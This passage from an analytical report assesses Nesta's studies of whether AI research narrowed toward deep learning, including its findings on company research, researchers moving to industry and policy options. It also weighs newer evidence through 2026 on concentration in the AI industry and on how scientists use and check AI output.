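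They also compared the network of topics in 2013–2016 with the one in 2019–2020. The average number of steps between two topics fell from 5.8 to 5.2, which they suggested could explain why diversity had stopped growing. But topics also move closer when researchers combine ideas that they used to keep apart, and diversity is supposed to encourage such combinations. If epidemiologists start using image recognition, the measured distance between the two topics shrinks and the Rao-Stirling index falls, other things equal, even though the research may be more creative than before.

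### Company research

In the first version, companies accounted for around 10 per cent of institutions' participation in AI papers, ten times their share in the rest of arXiv. The team took papers from after 2015 and compared those that had at least one company author with all the others. Because larger collections tend to cover more topics, the team drew 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The strongest finding about companies was that their samples were, on average, less diverse on every version of every measure.

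Company papers concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendations, advertising and running deep learning efficiently on graphics chips. Universities did relatively more work on health, law and ethics. They also specialised in self-driving vehicles, so commercial promise doesn't fully explain how topics were split between companies and universities.

Companies that publish on only a few topics don't necessarily make the whole field less diverse. Suppose universities publish 50 papers on topic A and 50 on topic B, and the distance between any two topics is 1. The Rao-Stirling index of diversity is then 0.5. If companies publish 50 papers on a new topic C, the index rises to 0.67, even though the companies' own diversity is zero. If they publish the 50 papers on A instead, it falls to 0.44. The companies' work on vision and language looks more like adding to A, because both topics were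 already growing fast.

The timing fits less well with the theory that companies narrowed AI research. Company participation almost doubled during the 2010s, and diversity rose for much of that time. The 15 most active companies contributed to about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, but to less than a fifth in early 2020, when diversity was flat.

Companies could also narrow the field by influencing what everyone else works on. In the revised version, company papers averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for other papers, and they still had about twice as many after Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic. So other researchers were paying attention to company work, but they might have chosen the same topics anyway. Company papers may also be cited more because companies publish only their best results or hire people whose work is already well known.

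Sixty per cent of company papers had a university co-author, so much of the "company" research was also university research. Companies may have been drawing academics towards their own interests, or academics interested in deep learning may have been going to companies for computing power.

In the revised version, the team also analysed 188 individual organisations, using a regression that relates diversity in each year to whether the organisation is a company, how much it publishes, and the year. They ran it for all nine versions of the measures, with and without fixed effects, which account for each organisation's permanent characteristics. Of the 18 resulting estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations, only five have t-values beyond 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level. The stars in the table don't reliably indicate significance,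 because even clearly insignificant estimates have them.

The models with fixed effects can't separate the effect of being a company from the effect of being Google, because Google is a company in every year of the data. Estimating both requires a further assumption, such as setting one organisation's own effect to zero, and the result depends on that assumption. In the first version, which covered 118 organisations, adding fixed effects changed one estimate from −0.41 to 0.51. Klinger and colleagues took this as a sign that organisations differ, but it is safer to disregard the company estimates from these models.

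In the estimates for individual organisations, Google and Microsoft appear narrow for their size, followed by leading American universities such as MIT and Stanford. Smaller universities outside the United States tended to be more diverse. Most of these differences are not statistically significant. If they are real, the leading laboratories, corporate and academic, may have more in common with each other than with the rest of the field.

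Klinger and colleagues present their findings as descriptive rather than causal. They also concede that some diversity may be inertia, with academics sticking to older methods out of habit or because they lack skills and equipment. The measures count this diversity the same as useful diversity.

### Researchers who moved to companies

In Nesta's *Better intelligence about artificial intelligence*, Mateos-Garcia asked whether a "brain drain" from universities was leaving less room for "public interest AI research". He studied the question with Stathoulopoulos and two Aalborg University researchers, Jurowetzki and Hain, in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). They collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and used the affiliations listed on them to reconstruct researchers' careers. They focused on 60,701 researchers whose work they could follow for at least five years. Of these,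 4,751, or 8 per cent, moved from academia to industry, and fewer moved the other way.

This method misses anyone who joined a company and never published again. Their knowledge became the most private, so the count may understate the problem.

Elite universities lost the most researchers to companies. A quarter of the researchers leaving the top five universities in the Nature Index, a ranking based on natural science research, went into industry. Google was the leading destination. The team used a survival model to estimate how researchers' characteristics affected the rate at which they moved. With only basic controls, deep learning researchers moved at a rate 76 per cent higher than others. Adding citations, output and co-authorship reduced the difference to 19 per cent. Researchers with twice as many accumulated citations moved at a rate about 31 per cent higher. Companies seem to have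 wanted influential researchers at least as much as deep learning specialists.

Jurowetzki and colleagues then matched each researcher who moved with one who stayed, based on field, gender, publications and citations. They gave the one who stayed an imaginary moving date and compared the pair's citation rankings before and after. Those who moved gained about 8 percentage points at first, then lost 0.7 points a year relative to those who stayed. At that rate the advantage disappears after about eleven years, close to the team's own estimate of ten.

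They saw this as a sign that AI knowledge was being privatised. Yet they estimated that researchers who moved to companies had more academic influence for a decade than if they had stayed. Part of the early gain may reflect companies' skill at spotting people whose reputations were already rising. The later decline is consistent with companies steering researchers towards internal work, but the team also suggested burnout as a possible cause.

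Citations are a poor guide to research that a company discourages, because no one can cite a project that the company stops before publication. The paper opens with Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its work on AI ethics, after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models.

Who works in AI may also affect which topics are studied. For Nesta's *Gender Diversity in AI Research*, published in July 2019, Stathoulopoulos, Mateos-Garcia and Hannah Owen examined 74,407 AI papers and found that 13.8 per cent of authors were women, compared with 15.5 per cent in the rest of arXiv. At Google the figure was 11.3 per cent. In Britain, papers on social topics with a female co-author used terms such as "fairness" and "health" more. But that comparison covers only two years, and the study inferred gender from names and left out China because the method worked poorly there.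 The findings don't establish that recruiting more women would change which topics the field studies.

### Policies to preserve diversity

Klinger and colleagues listed several ways to preserve diversity in AI research, but warned that they lacked the evidence to recommend any with confidence. Governments could help universities keep their researchers, recruit people from more varied backgrounds, or fund AI projects in areas that may need new methods. They could also support new benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, to show the strengths of alternatives to deep learning.

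Another option was to give academics enough computing power to work independently of companies. But if academics still use other methods partly because they lack computing power, this could backfire by making their research more like that of companies.

The team expected three obstacles. First, governments want economic results soon, so they too are drawn to the technology that works best today, especially if they believe they are in a race with other countries. The benefits of diversity may arrive much later and go to someone else. Second, officials lack information, because researchers can oversell their work to funders and unfashionable ideas are particularly hard to judge. Third, most public research budgets are small beside those of the large technology companies.

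For this last reason, Klinger and colleagues suggested changing what companies find profitable, for example by penalising algorithmic failures, taxing AI's environmental damage or restricting heavy use of personal data. In the 2017 error model, a fine raises the penalty for a wrong decision, so a more reliable method becomes worth developing. Officials don't need to know in advance which method that will be. But fines do little for an idea that is decades away from a product, as backpropagation once was, and such research would still need public money.

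## Influence, later work and newer evidence, 2022 to 2026

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) made early use of the narrowing result in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, which studied AI patents rather than AI papers. They compared four ways of finding AI among US patents from 1990 to 2019 and checked how closely each resulting set resembled a general purpose technology. The methods were a keyword search, a search for patents that cited AI papers, a combination of keywords and patent classification codes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and a machine learning classifier trained by the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

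| Method | Patents found | Average annual growth | Generality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | 16% | 0.76 |
| Citations to AI papers | 178,004 | 15% | 0.73 |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 14% | 0.72 |
| USPTO | 595,047 | 13% | 0.68 |

The generality index is one minus the Herfindahl index of citations from each field of technology, so it is higher when many fields cite the patents. All four methods agreed on only 10,859 of the 735,565 patents, or about 1.5 per cent. (The paper gives 1.36 per cent, which doesn't match its own totals.)

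The keyword patents, the smallest of the four sets, looked most like a general purpose technology. Hötte and colleagues suggested that this might be because AI research had narrowed towards deep learning, which the keywords captured well. That would fit the growth in keyword patents, which accelerated in the last few years of the data. But these patents were the most general set throughout the three decades, and a narrowing that began around 2017 can't explain a gap that already existed in the 1990s. The keyword list also covered robotics and symbolic systems, which represent knowledge as explicit rules and concepts.

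The patent data cover more fields than Nesta's 2018 study, which had looked for deep learning's spread only within computer science and statistics. The average AI patent drew citations from more fields of technology than the average American patent did, regardless of the method used to identify AI patents. But Hötte and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish AI's growth from that of other candidate general-purpose technologies, including nanotechnology. Patents also record inventions rather than their use, so AI's effect on the economy remained as uncertain as before.

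### From citation to policy

The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, part of a collection on AI in science, discusses the narrowing paper's policy implications more fully. It takes its evidence from the Nesta paper and closely follows the same argument, so it adds little independent support. It also presents the findings as firmer than they were. It describes diversity as starting to decline from the mid-2010s, although the team mostly found stagnation from about 2017. It also reports that companies' research was narrower even after controlling for each organisation's permanent characteristics, a comparison the team's models couldn't reliably make.

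The essay is more open about how uncertain the harm from a loss of diversity is. Concentrating on one design might simply save researchers from dead ends, and showing otherwise would require measuring the creativity, inclusiveness and resilience lost. Without such measurements, the essay relies on portfolio theory, which holds that investors should spread their money across assets whose returns don't move together. That supports keeping some alternatives to deep learning but doesn't settle how much to spend on them, since an investor who expects low returns from an asset may sensibly hold very little of it.

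The essay's proposals largely follow the paper's, but it also recommends that funders tolerate failure in projects outside deep learning and that universities copy industry's habit of sharing code and data. The essay is evidence that the argument had reached a forum for policymakers, but not that any government acted on it. The Nesta team says that Stanford University's AI Index and a World Economic Forum map of AI research used its data, but this isn't evidence of changed policy either.

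There is less evidence that the 2018 essay, *The complex economics of artificial intelligence*, influenced later work. The OECD essay raises the same concerns about lock-in and about technology that suits advertising better than health. It cites the narrowing paper and the study of researchers who moved to companies, but not the 2018 essay. The shared ideas don't establish influence, since many of them go back to Arthur and Acemoglu, whom the OECD essay cites directly.

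*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared five leading AI companies with six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a system's release, such as testing, and paid less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. This resembles the Nesta finding that companies did relatively little research on AI's effects on society. But the study covers one branch of research at a few leading institutions, so it doesn't show whether the whole field continued to narrow after 2020.

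Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI research has moved "decisively" from universities to private laboratories. They see the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, as a sign of this change. They think universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and keeping it reproducible. The OECD essay, by contrast, calls for more public computing power. The two proposals are partly compatible, because universities also need computing power, as well as access to companies' systems, to test those systems.

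### A study of scientists from inside Google

Mateos-Garcia moved to Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of one of the companies in the Nesta team's study of narrowing. There he, Mihai Codreanu of Google, and Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago led a study of how scientists use AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Fifteen of its 18 authors list an affiliation with Google or Google DeepMind. Because Google sells the technology whose benefits were being measured, the study's methods deserve a close look.

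The interactions come from a dataset that Google built to study AI across the whole economy. According to Google's *Understanding the AI economy*, it covers work in more than 800 occupations as well as everyday life. Codreanu and colleagues used classifiers to remove personal and educational use, kept the occupations that do most research, and looked for scientific work within them. The evidence on scientists therefore comes from only part of the 15 million interactions.

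At Nesta, Mateos-Garcia had worked mainly from published papers, which appear long after the research begins and contain little information about the tools used. Conversation logs show what people are doing now, but Google holds them, so outsiders can't check this part of the study as easily as they could an analysis of arXiv.

The team found that scientists used Gemini more than their share of employment would suggest. They mostly used language models for general analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for prediction, classification and generating data. Codreanu and colleagues call the two kinds of model economic complements, which means that people use more of one when the other becomes cheaper. The division of labour is consistent with that claim but isn't enough to establish it.

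Scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. According to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this average covers only researchers who reported a net saving. The scientists also estimated the savings themselves, and they may have misjudged how long tasks would have taken without AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the team recruited scientists through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent AI users. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much time scientists in general save.

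The survey also asked what happened after AI had done its part. The figures are those that Hall reports:

| Response | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Main bottleneck moved to a later stage in the past two years | 44% | All scientists surveyed |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses grew | 41% | All scientists surveyed |
| More than a tenth of the saved time goes on checking AI output | 89% | Those who save time |
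| More than a quarter of the saved time goes on checking | 46% | Those who save time |

For someone who saves seven hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is 1 hour 45 minutes. THE Journal describes the savings as net, so they may already allow for checking, and subtracting either figure from the seven hours could count that time twice.

A growing backlog of hypotheses could mean that AI suggests many good ideas or that it makes mediocre ones easy to produce. In an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu said that the team hadn't looked specifically at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. Without information on their quality, a longer list of hypotheses isn't evidence of faster discovery.

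About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most reported broader research agendas and greater ambition. The shift to safer projects resembles the earlier worry about narrowing, but it concerns all the sciences that use AI. Both responses could be accurate. A chemist and a biologist who learn about the same popular method each have more choice than before, but science as a whole becomes less diverse if both adopt it. A survey of individuals can't measure this loss of diversity, but Nesta's topic models could if someone applied them to papers from these fields.

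### Deep learning was not a dead end

This report makes its own comparisons between Mateos-Garcia's earlier claims and the newer evidence, which was not designed to test them. The easiest claim to judge is the worry that deep learning would run into limits and leave the economy committed to an inferior technology. In September 2026, roughly 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for some 90 years. Linford (2026) reports in *AI agents solve Navier-Stokes with a checkable proof* that Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, verified the result. Modern language models are deep neural networks, so a prediction in 2018 that the method would soon stall would have been badly wrong.

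Mateos-Garcia had treated a dead end as a risk worth insuring against, without predicting that it would happen. That insurance may have been worthwhile even if the dead end never comes, but how much to buy depends on how likely the loss is. In Acemoglu's model of research diversity, a planner puts less effort into an alternative when it is less likely to replace today's technology. Deep learning's success since 2018 should lower most people's estimate of the chance that a rival method will replace it, and therefore how much public money they would spend on rival methods for the sake of resilience.

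The argument that diversity gives inventors more to combine has held up better. Lean follows explicit logical rules and comes from a different tradition from neural networks. Combining the two resembles the Nesta team's example of AlphaGo and supports maintaining other methods for use with deep learning, whether or not they could ever replace it.

None of this shows that deep learning was the best available path, because nobody can observe what another approach would have achieved with the same money and computing power. In Arthur's model, an inferior technology can become locked in and still progress enormously, since it also improves with every adopter. Some of the faults critics complained about persist, and scientists still spend time checking the models' output for errors.

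### Concentration and downloadable models

Mateos-Garcia's expectation that AI would become more concentrated looks more accurate, since a few companies build the strongest models. According to Chesterman and Loy, the data, computing power and skilled people that large language models now require keep the most advanced work in private companies, and the leading models are increasingly proprietary.

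But the 2018 essay predicted that concentration would come from secrecy and mistrust of suppliers. The need for data and computing power is closer to the explanation in the narrowing paper. Private control is also spread across several firms, with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others competing to build the best model.

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released powerful models that anyone can download, which is evidence against concentration. Smaller firms can adapt these models instead of buying from a few American suppliers or going without. How much this reduces concentration depends on how many firms use the models and for what.

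Downloadable models also ease the information problem, because a buyer can test one on its own data and keep using it if the supplier changes its terms. They do much less to increase thematic diversity, because a company that adapts a Chinese language model doesn't have to pay to train one but is still using deep learning. Competition between suppliers can therefore increase without widening the range of methods.

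### Who or what does the checking

In 2017, Mateos-Garcia argued that organisations would spend more and more on people to check algorithms' decisions. The 2026 survey supports part of this. Checking takes up a noticeable share of the time AI saves, and Codreanu told Gamble he expects people to keep validating results at least in the short and medium term. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. It draws on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, so it is not independent confirmation.

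Evidence from another company suggests that scientists check AI output selectively. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. All three list OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as an affiliation. On average, the academics followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the same kind of task needed more scientific expertise. This is roughly the behaviour the 2017 model implies if mistakes on expert questions are more common or more harmful. But some follow-ups may be requests for clarification or revision rather than checks, and the messages don't show what scientists verify elsewhere.

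A single survey can't show whether the burden is growing. The error model implies that better AI should reduce it. In the 2017 example, where a correct decision gains 1 and an error loses 20, checking every decision adds 2.1 to its average value when the algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time, but only 0.21 when it is right 99 per cent of the time. If each check uses resources worth 1, checking is worthwhile only in the first case. As AI improved, scientists would check less, unless they also gave it harder or riskier work.

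Reading AI output is only part of the bottleneck in the survey. Nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and closer to a third did in engineering and the physical sciences. Health and life scientists spent the largest share of their saved time on validation, which can mean laboratory tests. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that physical ones can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive.

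Mathematics has moved furthest from human checking. Lean can verify every step of a proof much faster than people can read it, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The expectation that the cost of human checkers would keep growing now looks wrong for proofs. A new drug would still need testing in living cells and eventually in patients, even with more human checkers or a better proof checker.
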